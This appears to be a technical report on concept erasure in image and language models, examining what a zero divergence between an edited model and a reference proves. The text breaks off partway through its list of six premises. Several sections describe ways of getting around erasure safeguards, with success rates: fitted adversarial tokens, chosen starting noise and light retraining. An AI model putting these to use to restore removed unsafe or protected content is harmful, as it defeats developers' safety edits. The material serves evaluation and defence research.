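# When a Zero Divergence Shows That a Concept Has Been Removed from a Generative Model

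## What it means to remove a concept from a generative model

Concept removal, also called concept erasure or concept unlearning, means editing a trained generative model so that it stops producing chosen content, such as an artist's style, a person's face, a kind of object or a body of facts. Developers usually do this because of copyright complaints, privacy requests or safety rules, and because retraining a large model without the unwanted material costs too much. One way to check that the edit worked is to compare the edited model with a reference that lacks the concept and look for any remaining difference in concept-related output. People use "removed" in several senses, and the meaning of finding no difference depends on which sense is intended.

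Van Gogh's style is a common test case. Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generates images from written prompts, imitates it readily. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the model was asked for the style, an automatic style classifier picked Van Gogh as its first guess for 76% of the images. Three of nine edited versions of the model scored 0% on the same test. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) also reports a zero, on 50 prompts, for a newer image model, FLUX.1 Schnell, but it gives no score for the unedited model, so the size of the drop is unknown. A model that had never seen a Van Gogh would presumably score near zero as well, so nobody could tell it from the edited models by the classifier's results alone.

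The zero does not prove that the style is gone, because two of the three models with that result could still produce it. Xiang and colleagues also tried less ordinary ways to get the style back. One was to fit an artificial word, a string of numbers that stands in for the style inside the prompt. This recovered the style in 44% of cases from a model that an edit called AdvUnlearn had brought to zero. Another method uses no text and works backward from a picture to the random noise from which the model could produce it. That recovered the style in 68% of cases from the AdvUnlearn model and 46% from a model edited with a method called STEREO, compared with 76% from the unedited model. The model that Xiang and colleagues edited with their own method stayed at 0% under all seven probes.

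### A model as a distribution over outputs

An image model given the same prompt twice produces two different pictures. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt at each step, so new noise gives a new picture. A language model picks one fragment of text after another, also partly at random. In both cases the prompt x determines only how probable each output y is, so a generative model is a conditional distribution, P(y | x). *Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes every removal method as a way of turning P(y | x) into another distribution, Q(y | x), whatever happens inside the network.

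Let h(x, y) be 1 if output y shows the concept, 0 if it does not, and a value in between if the concept comes in degrees. The classifier's score is the expected value E[h(x, y)], with x drawn from the test prompts and y drawn from Q(y | x). The 76% and the 0% are estimates of this quantity before and after an edit.

It is easy to get a low detection score for a concept if the rest of the model's behavior is ignored. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, tested an edit called SAeUron that left no detectable Van Gogh in any image. When they asked the same model for apples, cups, sofas, bicycles and dogs, they detected none of those either, because the edit had wrecked the model. A definition of removal therefore has to describe what the outputs should look like as well as what they should lack, and the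 classical account of what they should look like comes from retraining.

### The forget set, the retain set and the retain-only model

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out the classical account of removal for language models. The developer chooses a forget set F, the examples to be removed from the training data D. The remaining examples form the retain set. A new model trained from scratch on the retain set alone shows how the original would have turned out without the forget set. An edit to the original succeeds if the result is indistinguishable from this retain-only model, or close enough.

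"Indistinguishable" needs a careful definition because training is random. The starting weights and the order of the examples differ from run to run, so retraining yields a distribution of possible models, and the edit may too. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) adopts a widely used definition from earlier work, which has two tolerances, ε and δ. For any set of possible models, the probability that the edit produces a model in that set must be at most exp(ε) times the probability that retraining does, plus δ, and the same must hold with the two swapped. If both tolerances are zero, the finished weights provide no evidence of which procedure produced them.

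By this standard, a lower score on questions about the forget set can be a worse result. A model trained only on the retain set may still get some of these questions partly right from general knowledge. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model that refuses every such question scores lower than this retain-only model, and is further from it than a model that answers some of them.

Hardly anyone has the compute to train the retain-only model, so most testers have to construct a reference in a way that requires less. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to exclude explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, the filtered model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Leaving data out therefore does not guarantee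 a model without the concept, perhaps because the filter missed some explicit images or because the model could put the concept together from the remaining data.

### How the edits work

Most edits do one of three things. The first is to redirect the concept's prompt to the output of another concept. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) generate about 1,000 images from plain painting prompts, add "in the style of Van Gogh" to those prompts, and adjust the weights to bring the model's output distribution for the longer prompts as close as they can to its distribution for the plain ones. This takes around five minutes per concept. The second is to raise the loss, a measure of the model's error, on the forget set through gradient ascent, the reverse of ordinary training. Kumari and colleagues found that this damaged neighboring concepts.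 The third is to disturb the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes between prompt and output. *ActErase* (2026) redirects them without retraining, and its test styles include Van Gogh, Leonardo and Picasso. Developers can also edit a language model by overwriting a fact with a false one or training the model to reply that it does not know.

The part of the network that an edit changes matters as much as the method. Gandikota and colleagues tested two versions of their method on Van Gogh's style. Changing only the layers through which the prompt influences the image removed the style when the prompt named him and left other painters' styles almost unchanged. Changing the other layers weakened his style whether or not the prompt named him, but it also weakened parts of other artists' styles. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion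 Models?*, describe a similar contrast between avoidance, where the edit steers generation away from a concept the model could still produce, and destruction, where the edit makes images of the concept themselves improbable.

With ordinary prompts, editing only a model's prompt layers and applying gradient ascent give similar results. In tests on ten objects and three art styles, Lu and colleagues found the concept in 3.6% of images after the prompt-layer edit and 0.6% after gradient ascent. When they searched for an artificial word to bring the concept back, it appeared in 65.9% and 0.6% of images, respectively. However, recognition of unrelated concepts was lower after gradient ascent, at 52.2% compared with 71.3% after the prompt-layer edit.

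### Untraining and unlearning

The forget set is usually only a sample of the concept, although the discussion so far has treated the two as the same. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the literature has conflated two goals, which they call untraining and unlearning. Untraining undoes the influence of the particular examples in the forget set, so the edited model has to match one retrained without those examples. Unlearning removes the whole subdistribution those examples came from, including cases of the concept that nobody listed, so the edited model has to match one retrained without any example of the concept.

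Their illustration is a dataset of simple shapes, in which the forget set consists of two circles and one star. The original model predicts every shape correctly. After perfect untraining it gets the star wrong, because few other stars remain to learn from, but it still gets both circles right, since the retain set has plenty of circles. After unlearning it gets all circles and all stars wrong, including those that were never in the forget set, and everything else right. (They simply assume here that a model which has never seen a circle cannot handle one. In real data it might manage fairly well, and then unlearning would only require the edited model to do no better.)

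A model can therefore meet the untraining standard and fail completely at unlearning. Suppose the training data hold 5,000 pictures in Van Gogh's style and the developer lists 50 of them. A model retrained without the 50 still has 4,950 to learn from and will produce the style about as well as before. The original model is already close to this retain-only model, so the correct way to untrain the 50 pictures may be to do nothing. Triantafillou and colleagues make the general point using memorization scores. An example's score is the probability that the model gets it right when the example was in the training data, minus the probability when it was not. If every listed example scores near zero, untraining requires almost no change to the model, but unlearning may require a large one.

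A model trained without the 50 listed pictures produces Van Goghs on request. If a test uses that model as the reference, an edited model that matches it exactly, with a measured difference of zero, also produces them.

Papers use different terms for the same distinction. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified forget set, which Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining."

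Unlearning is the goal that fits a request to remove a style, but it is much harder to define. Nobody has a complete list of the training images from which a model learned Van Gogh's style, and Gandikota and colleagues give this as their reason for working from the concept's name instead of from data. It is also unclear where the list should end. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also remove related styles such as Edvard Munch's, but have no answer. For very general abilities, such as detecting edges, Triantafillou and colleagues concede that there may be no natural set of examples to leave out, and that their definition does not apply.

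### Three claims that "removed" can make

Even with the concept pinned down, a developer who reports its removal may be claiming any of three things.

The ordinary-prompt claim is that the model does not produce the concept when people ask for it in the usual way. In the notation above, E[h(x, y)] for standard prompts is zero, or as low as in a model that never had the concept. The drop from 76% to 0% on Van Gogh is evidence for this claim.

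The any-prompt claim is that no prompt brings the concept out. Testing it requires the worst case rather than the average over standard prompts. Feng and colleagues define the worst case as the highest value that E[h(x, y)] reaches over a family of prompt distributions, which may include paraphrases, partial clues and deliberate attacks. The AdvUnlearn model satisfies the ordinary-prompt claim at 0% but fails this one at 44%. For STEREO, the artificial word recovered the style only 4% of the time, while the chosen noise recovered it 46% of the time. Whether its edit comes close to passing therefore depends on whether the starting noise counts as part of the prompt. It probably should for someone who runs the model on their own machine, since they can set the noise to whatever they like.

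The weights claim is that the edited weights give no head start to anyone who trains the model further to bring the concept back. Q(y | x) cannot express this, because two models with identical outputs can respond differently to more training. In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues described their removal as permanent and said that even users with the weights could not get around it. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tested their method and one other, and recovered erased concepts with light further training. A quick recovery does not by itself prove a head start, though, because a model that had never seen the concept might learn it just as quickly.

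In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the edited models on pictures of other celebrities. In the model edited with EraseDiff, this training raised recognition of the erased faces from 0% to 69%. The model could not have learned those faces from pictures of other people, so the information must still have been in its weights after the edit. With a different edit, Unified Concept Editing, recognition rose only from 0.1% to 0.4%.

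Which claims a developer needs depends on what access others have to the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers and offers no further training doesn't need the weights claim, but it still has to consider unusual prompts. A company that publishes the weights needs all three claims. The edit that Xiang and colleagues propose has good evidence for the ordinary-prompt claim and, within the seven probes tested, for the any-prompt claim. They report no relearning test, so their zero divergences don't settle the weights claim.

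## What divergences measure and what a value of zero means

A divergence compares two probability distributions, here the edited model's and the reference's, and a proper divergence is zero only when they are identical. A detection rate describes only one model, so an edited model that never produces a Van Gogh has a detection rate of 0%, but its divergence is above zero if the reference occasionally produces one.

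### The main divergences

For a fixed prompt, let Q(y) be the probability that the edited model produces output y, and R(y) the probability that the reference does. The formulas below are sums over all possible outputs. For continuous outputs, densities replace the probabilities and integrals replace the sums.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the reference is

KL(Q‖R) = Σ Q(y) ln[Q(y) / R(y)].

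The divergence KL(Q‖R) is the average, over outputs drawn from the model Q, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each output is under Q than under the reference R. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If the model can produce something that the reference never produces, the ratio has a zero denominator and the divergence is infinite. Swapping the two gives KL(R‖Q), which averages over the reference's outputs and usually has a different value. It is infinite when the model cannot produce something that the reference can.

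KL is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The proof uses the fact that ln t is at most t − 1 for any positive number t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = R(y)/Q(y) and averaging over the model's outputs shows that KL(Q‖R) is never negative, and that it is zero only if the ratio is 1 for every output the model can produce. The reference then gives those outputs a total probability of 1, so it cannot produce any others.

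Jeffreys divergence is the sum KL(Q‖R) + KL(R‖Q). It treats the two distributions alike, but it is infinite whenever either part is.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinities by comparing each distribution with their even mixture, M = ½(Q + R):

JS(Q, R) = ½ KL(Q‖M) + ½ KL(R‖M).

Suppose someone flips a fair coin to decide which of two models makes an image. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models is the average information the image gives about the result of the flip. It reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69 nats, when the two models have no outputs in common.

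Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event A:

TV(Q, R) = max |Q(A) − R(A)| = ½ Σ |Q(y) − R(y)|.

The total variation distance (TV) between two models' image distributions runs from 0 to 1. If both models are equally likely to have made an image, someone who sees it can correctly guess which one did with probability at most ½(1 + TV).

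The squared Hellinger distance measures how little the distributions overlap, also on a scale from 0 to 1:

H²(Q, R) = ½ Σ (√Q(y) − √R(y))² = 1 − Σ √(Q(y)R(y)).

Papers differ on whether to include a factor of ½ in the definitions of total variation and squared Hellinger distance. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) omits it from both, so its values are twice those of the definitions that include it.

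Rényi divergence is a family with an adjustable order α:

D_α(Q‖R) = [1/(α − 1)] ln Σ Q(y)^α R(y)^(1−α).

A higher order of Rényi divergence gives more weight to outputs that are much more probable under the model than under the reference. The divergence becomes KL in the limit as the order approaches 1, and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest ratio Q(y)/R(y). As Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Unseen Threat*, certified unlearning applies Rényi divergence to distributions over whole models instead of outputs.

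KL divergence in either direction, Jeffreys, Jensen–Shannon, total variation, squared Hellinger and Rényi divergence of any order above zero are zero only for identical distributions. Rényi divergence of order 0 can also be zero for different distributions. It equals −ln R(A), where R is the reference distribution and A is the set of outputs the model can produce, so it is zero whenever the model can produce everything the reference can. An unedited model that generates Van Gogh-style images most of the time could therefore score zero against a reference that never generates one.

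Van Erven and Harremoës show that processing the outputs of both models in the same way can never increase a Rényi divergence, including KL. A test that looks only at the concept might process each image by replacing it with a classifier's yes or no. The concept-restricted divergence is therefore at most as large as the full-output divergence. It is zero if the full outputs match exactly, but it can also be zero when the outputs differ in other respects.

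### Scores that can be zero for different distributions

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard score for image generators, is not a proper divergence in this sense. A tester passes two sets of images through Inception, an image-classification network, and keeps the 2,048 numbers, or features, that it computes for each image. For each set they then calculate the mean m of the features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The score is

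FID = ‖m_Q − m_R‖² + Tr[Σ_Q + Σ_R − 2(Σ_Q^½ Σ_R Σ_Q^½)^½],

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, explains that this is a true distance between two Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions with those means and covariances. Real features need not follow a Gaussian distribution, though, and nothing else about them enters the formula.

The Fréchet distance can be zero between two very different distributions. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. A standard normal variable has mean 0 and variance 1, and so does a variable that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero. But the normal variable has zero probability of being exactly +1 or −1, so the total variation distance between the two is 1, the highest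 possible, and their KL divergence is infinite in both directions.

Different distributions can also have an FID of zero in more than one dimension. *FLD+* (2024) gives the example of a Gaussian and a mixture of four Gaussians with the same overall mean and covariance. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, states the general result that every feature distribution with a finite, nonzero covariance has the same mean and covariance as some different distribution. An FID of zero therefore cannot prove that a model's feature distribution matches any such reference.

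Chen also started from random noise and adjusted 512 small images until the mean and covariance of their Inception features approached those of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while a second set of real photographs scored 58.6. Lower scores are supposed to be better, though with so few images even real photographs score well above zero. An edit is unlikely to produce such images by accident. A more realistic worry for concept removal is that a concept in one image out of 1,000 barely changes the mean or the covariance.

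Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can avoid this problem, depending on the tester's choice of kernel, a function k(y, y′) that scores how similar two outputs are. Squared MMD is the average similarity between two outputs of the model, plus the average similarity between two outputs of the reference, minus twice the average similarity between one output of each. A kernel is "characteristic" if two different distributions never have the same average similarity to every possible output. With such a kernel, MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls with distance along a bell curve, is characteristic, but polynomial kernels are not.

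Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a common alternative to FID, uses a cubic polynomial kernel. Chen points out that KID is zero for any two distributions whose moments, the averages of powers and products of the features, agree up to the third order. The normal variable and the ±1 variable also meet this condition, since both are symmetric and so have a third moment of zero. They first differ in the fourth moment, which is 3 for the normal variable and 1 for the ±1 variable. A Gaussian kernel of width 1 distinguishes them, with a squared MMD of about 0.044. But even a characteristic kernel compares only features, so it treats two images with the same features as identical.

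### One output in 1,000

Proper divergences are all zero in the same cases, but their values can be very different when two distributions differ slightly. Suppose the reference never shows the concept and the edited model shows it once in every 1,000 outputs. If we consider only whether the concept appears, the reference has probabilities 1 and 0 for "absent" and "present", and the edited model has 0.999 and 0.001.

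The model shows the concept in 0.1% of its outputs and the reference shows it in none, so KL(model‖reference) contains the term 0.001 × ln(0.001/0) and is infinite. KL(reference‖model) averages only over the reference's outputs, so it is ln(1/0.999), or about 0.0010 nats. Jensen–Shannon compares each distribution with their mixture, which shows the concept in 0.05% of outputs, and is about 0.00035 nats. The table also includes a model that shows the concept in 76% of outputs, the rate for Van Gogh's style in the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4.

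| Measure | Concept in 0.1% of outputs | Concept in 76% of outputs | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(model‖reference) | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| KL(reference‖model) | 0.0010 | 1.43 | infinite |
| Jeffreys | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.00035 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Total variation | 0.001 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.0005 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Rényi of order 0, model‖reference | 0 | 0 | infinite |

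A million images from the first model would include about 1,000 with the concept. One developer could report a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.00035 for this model and another an infinite KL divergence, and both could be correct. The infinite value is not very informative either, because it is the same for a model that shows the concept in most of its images. It also depends on the reference never showing the concept. If the reference showed it once in 10,000 outputs, KL(model‖reference) would fall from infinity to about 0.0014.

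Small values are hard to interpret even when everyone uses the same divergence. KL(reference‖model) is also about 0.0010 when some feature appears in 50% of the reference's images and 52.2% of the model's, which is harmless for most purposes. A small KL does guarantee a small total variation, because Pinsker's inequality, with the definitions used here, limits total variation to at most √(KL/2). A KL of 0.0010 therefore means that no event differs in probability by more than about 2.2 percentage points. A small total variation does not guarantee a small KL, since in the example total variation is 0.001 and KL is infinite.

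The choice of proper divergence does not matter when the value is exactly zero, but the meaning of a small but nonzero value depends on the divergence, its direction and the reference's own rate. Testers are nearly always in the second situation, because they estimate divergences from finite samples and need significance tests to interpret the result.

### How a divergence becomes a training loss

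Developers also use divergences to make the edit. Kumari and colleagues, for example, match the output for a Van Gogh prompt to the output for a plain painting prompt, often called the anchor. The probability of a complete image under a diffusion model is hard to calculate directly, but the model's step-by-step structure makes the comparison manageable. *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (Novello, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivation.

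The derivation starts from the KL divergence between two distributions over whole sequences of images, from pure noise to the finished picture. One distribution comes from the original model with the anchor prompt, and the other from the edited model with the concept prompt. Each denoising step depends only on the current noisy image and the prompt, so the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The starting noise has the same distribution in both models, so it cancels out. This leaves, for each step, a KL divergence between the two models' distributions for the next image, given the same current image.

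Each of these distributions is a Gaussian. The network's prediction sets its mean μ, and its variance σ² is fixed in advance. For two Gaussians with the same variance, the KL divergence is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (2σ²).

The training loss is therefore a weighted squared error between the original network's prediction for the plain prompt and the edited network's prediction for the Van Gogh prompt. A developer can calculate it without estimating any probabilities.

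For a single Gaussian step, the direction of the KL divergence doesn't matter, but it still affects which noisy images the loss is averaged over. These images come from the original model with the anchor prompt, so the whole objective is KL(reference‖model), the direction that gave 0.0010 instead of infinity in the example above. Partly denoised images that are already turning into Van Goghs may therefore contribute very little to the average.

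### Does the choice of divergence matter for training?

Novello and colleagues replace KL with the wider family of f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(Q‖R) = Σ R(y) f(Q(y)/R(y)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. KL, Jeffreys, Jensen–Shannon, total variation and squared Hellinger all belong to this family. Novello and colleagues state that the ideal solution is the same for every f, because the loss is smallest when the two distributions match. Strictly, f also has to bend at 1. The straight line f(u) = u − 1 satisfies the definition, but it gives zero for any two distributions that can produce the same outputs.

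The choice of f-divergence does affect how training reaches the solution. With squared Hellinger, the training signal from each example is the ordinary squared-error signal multiplied by exp(−error), so examples with a very large error have little influence. With the χ² divergence, the multiplier is exp(error), so those examples dominate. At an error of 3, the multipliers are about 0.05 and 20.

In experiments, the choice of loss mostly affected how much the edit damaged other concepts. Novello and colleagues removed Salvador Dalí's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured recognition with CLIP, a model that scores how well images match text. The squared-error loss reduced recognition of Dalí from 80% to 7%, and the Hellinger loss reduced it to 10%. Recognition of the cartoon dog Snoopy, which the edit was meant to preserve, fell from 100% to 67% with squared error but stayed at 100%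 with Hellinger. Both losses roughly halved recognition of Van Gogh. When the target was the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, recognition of Snoopy was 97% with Hellinger and 70% with squared error, but Hellinger left the cat recognizable in 70% of images, compared with 53% for squared error. Novello and colleagues write in their abstract that the Hellinger loss consistently dominates squared error, but these results support that only for preserving other concepts, not for removing the target.

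How a developer calculates a divergence can matter more than which divergence they choose. In a test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the method of Kumari and colleagues, which uses the squared-error form of KL, left Van Gogh recognizable in 20% of images. Novello and colleagues also trained a version that estimates KL with a second neural network, and it left him recognizable in 100%. A perfect match would minimize either loss, so the difference must come from how training went. Novello and colleagues note that such estimates are rough with the small batches of images that developers use for these edits.

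Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion: in their framework, the choice of divergence changes the ideal solution itself. Instead of naming an anchor to imitate, they ask for the distribution closest to the original model that is at least a set distance from the concept. Let P be the original distribution and U the distribution of the concept. They solve three versions of the problem:

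- Minimize KL(Q‖P) while keeping KL(Q‖U) above a threshold. The solution is proportional to a ratio, Pᵃ/Uᵇ, with positive exponents a and b.
- Minimize KL(P‖Q) while keeping KL(U‖Q) above a threshold. The solution is proportional to a difference, P − aU.
- Minimize KL(Q‖P) while keeping the average value of U over the model's outputs below a threshold. The solution is proportional to P·exp(−aU).

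An example with three Gaussian clusters, one of which is to be removed, illustrates the contrast. The ratio removes the cluster but also pushes the other two away from where it was, because U is tiny far from the concept and dividing by it greatly raises the probability of outputs there. The exponential factor is close to 1 far from the concept, so the remaining clusters don't move. Khalafi and colleagues found a similar advantage in Stable Diffusion 1.4 when they removed horses from pictures of cowboys. At the same level of removal, their third version stayed closer to the original cowboys than a ratio-based method did.

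The two frameworks are compatible. Novello and colleagues give the model a fixed target, and every proper divergence is zero when the model matches it. Khalafi and colleagues balance two conflicting aims, so their solution has a divergence from the original above zero, and the best compromise depends on which divergence is used.

Their solutions also show that even perfect training may not remove the concept completely. In the first and third versions, every output that was possible before the edit keeps some probability, perhaps very small. KL(model‖reference) would therefore still be infinite if the reference never shows the concept. Real training adds a further gap between the model and the ideal solution, because the network may be unable to represent that solution. Khalafi and colleagues expect this gap to be large when the concept is entangled with material the developer wants to keep,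 or when the edit changes only a small set of added weights.

### What a training loss of zero covers

A training loss is averaged over the training inputs, so a loss of zero shows a match only on those inputs. For the squared-error loss above, the inputs are the chosen concept prompts combined with noisy images from the anchor prompt. They would not normally include an artificial word like the one that recovered Van Gogh's style from the AdvUnlearn model.

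Leghettas and Püschel (2026), in *BEM*, make the same point about flow matching models such as FLUX, which predict a velocity that carries noise toward an image. Their losses are Bregman divergences, which include squared error and are zero only when the predicted velocity equals the target. They observe that even a loss of zero would not show how well the model had erased the concept or retained everything else. They therefore choose the loss using a separate score that measures both erasure and retention on fresh noisy images. On prompts for bloody gore, 14.4% of the resulting model's images were unsafe, compared with 53.9% for GEM, an earlier method whose loss they had replaced. Retention of other material improved for two of the concepts they removed, held steady for one and got worse for two.

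## The argument from zero divergence to removal

After training, developers test the finished model on fresh outputs. Requiring its complete outputs to match the reference's exactly would be too strict. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) reports a statistical test that distinguished a retrained model from other models trained from scratch on the same retain set, only because their training used a different batch size or half as many steps. None of these models had seen the forget set. A test limited to the concept avoids such false alarms, but a zero on it shows less than a match between complete outputs would.

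### The test

The test needs a set of prompts, the edited or "unlearned" model Q, a reference distribution R and a concept measure h, which gives each output a concept value such as a classifier's yes or no. For each prompt x, the tester generates outputs from both models, passes them through h and records how often each value v comes up. For the unlearned model, the probability of value v is

Q_h(v | x) = Σ Q(y | x), summed over all outputs y with h(x, y) = v,

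and R_h(v | x) is the same sum for the reference. The concept-restricted divergence for the prompt is KL(Q_h‖R_h), and the overall result is its average over the prompts.

*TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) uses a distribution as a training target that could also serve as the reference for this test, with its measure of evidence for the concept, E, as the concept measure. To construct the distribution, it multiplies the original model's probability for each image by exp(−βE), where β controls the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results for each prompt so that they add up to 1. To calculate E, it uses CLIP to score the image's similarity to a few short descriptions of the concept (four for Pikachu) and averages the scores. If the average is below a threshold, E is zero.

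If the overall result is exactly zero, every concept value v is equally frequent under both models for every tested prompt x, so Q_h(v | x) = R_h(v | x). This follows because KL is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions. Someone who sees only the concept values can't guess which model they came from better than chance, however many they see. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for comparing image unlearning methods, likewise interprets a Jensen–Shannon divergence of zero as showing identical output distributions only for the tested samples.

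The proof relies on comparing the models one prompt at a time. Suppose the reference shows the concept in 2% of its outputs for each of two prompts, while the unlearned model shows it in 4% for one prompt and 0% for the other. If the tester pools equal numbers of outputs from the two prompts, both models have a rate of 2% and the pooled divergence is zero.

Removal also doesn't require a zero divergence, because a model that shows the concept less often than the reference has a divergence above zero. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a common one-sided requirement that an observer of the unlearned model's outputs should learn no more about the forgotten data than an observer of the retrained model's outputs.

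Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, proposed an early version of this test for image classifiers. An attacker who has the model's weights uses a "readout function" to calculate a quantity from them. The edit succeeds against that function if the quantity has the same distribution as it would for a model trained without the forget set, so that the KL divergence between the two distributions is zero. The probabilities come from the randomness of training rather than of generating outputs, but the mathematics is the same.

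Golatkar and colleagues also prove a limit on what the attacker can learn if the divergence is above zero. The average information that the quantity gives about any attribute of the forget set, such as whose photographs it contains, is at most the KL divergence averaged over the possible forget sets. At zero, the attacker learns nothing from the weights beyond what the retain set already reveals. The retain set may still reveal something about the forgotten images. Golatkar and colleagues note that if all the training images are of faces, anyone can infer that the forgotten ones probably show two eyes.

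### Splitting the full divergence

The rule that processing both models' outputs in the same way never increases KL is the data-processing inequality. For the concept measure, it gives

KL(Q_h‖R_h) ≤ KL(Q‖R).

The rule also covers processing that is partly random. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a chapter of lecture notes, derives the inequality from the chain rule for KL, which also gives the exact size of the decrease. *Non-Stochastic CDF Estimation Using Threshold Queries* (2023) writes out the version for a function of the outcome. For a fixed prompt and the concept measure h, it is

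KL(Q‖R) = KL(Q_h‖R_h) + Σ Q_h(v) KL(Q(· | v)‖R(· | v)).

The first term is the concept-restricted divergence. The second term, the remainder, is the average difference between the two models' outputs when their concept values are the same. The sum runs over all concept values v, and Q(· | v) is the distribution of the unlearned model's outputs that have value v.

The proof starts with the probability of an output, which is the probability of its concept value times the probability of the output given that value: Q(y) = Q_h(v)Q(y | v), and likewise for R. Taking the logarithm of Q(y)/R(y) turns the product into a sum, and averaging over the unlearned model's outputs gives the two terms above. The remainder is an average of KL divergences, so it is never negative, and the data-processing inequality follows.

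The concept-restricted divergence is a lower bound on how much the full outputs differ, so when it is zero, the rest of the outputs can still differ by any amount.

### Equal concept rates, different lighting

Suppose outputs differ only in whether they show the concept and whether the scene is set in daylight or at night. The reference model and the unlearned model both show the concept in 2% of outputs. Half of the reference model's scenes are in daylight, compared with 90% of the unlearned model's. The two features are independent in both models, so the probability of each combination is the product of the probabilities of its two features.

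| Output | Unlearned model | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Concept, daylight | 1.8% | 1% |
| Concept, night | 0.2% | 1% |
| No concept, daylight | 88.2% | 49% |
| No concept, night | 9.8% | 49% |

The concept values have probabilities of 2% and 98% under both models, so the concept-restricted divergence is 0. Among outputs with the same concept value, the two models still differ in their lighting, by

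0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368 nats.

This is the same whether or not the concept is present, so the remainder is 0.02 × 0.368 + 0.98 × 0.368 = 0.368. The full KL(unlearned‖reference) is therefore about 0.368 nats, and all of it comes from the lighting.

A difference of this size is easy to notice. Suppose someone flips a coin to choose one of the models and generates ten outputs, nine of them in daylight. The odds are then about 40 to 1 that the outputs came from the unlearned model. Their concept values alone would leave the odds at 1 to 1.

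Whether the 0.368 nats matter depends on what the second feature is. If it is daylight, the increase may be a harmless side effect of the edit. But if it is swirling brushstrokes, and the concept measure is a classifier that recognizes Van Gogh's style only by its colors, the unlearned model would be closer to Van Gogh's style than the reference is, and all the numbers would be the same.

### When the concept value is sufficient

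The remainder is zero if, among outputs with the same concept value, the two models have identical distributions. Statisticians then call the concept value a *sufficient* statistic for distinguishing the models, because the rest of the output gives no further information about which model produced it.

The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare compare a Gaussian distribution with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak. Both are symmetric around zero, so a value and its negative are equally likely under each. Dropping the minus signs from a sample therefore loses information about the numbers but doesn't make the distributions any harder to tell apart, which means the absolute value is sufficient. In the lighting example, the sufficient statistic is the lighting, and a measure that recorded only daylight or night would give the full 0.368 nats.

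*Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* (2015) proves that sufficient statistics preserve every divergence that obeys the data-processing inequality, and credits Kullback and Leibler with the original result for KL. Conversely, if applying a statistic to the outputs leaves a finite KL divergence unchanged, the statistic is sufficient.

George and colleagues construct the reference by multiplying each image's probability under the original model by a factor that depends only on E, then rescaling for each prompt. E is therefore sufficient for distinguishing the original from the reference. In the simplest case, E is 1 for a Van Gogh and 0 for anything else. If the original produces Van Goghs 76% of the time, a β of about 5.0 reduces the rate to 2%. KL(original‖reference) is then about 2.43 nats, and the remainder is zero.

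If an edit only reweighted the original model's outputs by their concept value, E would also be sufficient for comparing the unlearned model with this reference, and a concept-restricted divergence of zero would prove that the full outputs match. But real edits change a network's weights or activations, which may change anything else about the outputs. The edit that left no detectable Van Goghs but also no detectable apples or bicycles could have had a concept-restricted divergence of zero and a very large remainder.

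### Six premises

Someone who infers from a concept-restricted divergence of zero that the concept has been removed relies on six further premises. Researchers have questioned individual premises in papers on unlearning, but the full list is this report's own analysis. Each premise is listed with a case in which it fails and the conclusion is false.

1. The reference lacks the concept. As Golatkar and colleagues point out, an unedited model gets a divergence of zero if the reference comes from training on all the data, including the forget set.
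2. The concept measure captures the concept. A classifier that answers "no" for every image gives a zero for any two models.
3. Changes elsewhere in the output do not carry the concept. If the unlearned model sets 90% of its scenes in daylight because a forgotten painter did, anyone who counts them can learn this about his work, even if no single picture is in his style.
4. The tested prompts stand for all prompts. A model may produce no Van Goghs when the prompt names him, but plenty when it asks for "the painter who cut off his ear".
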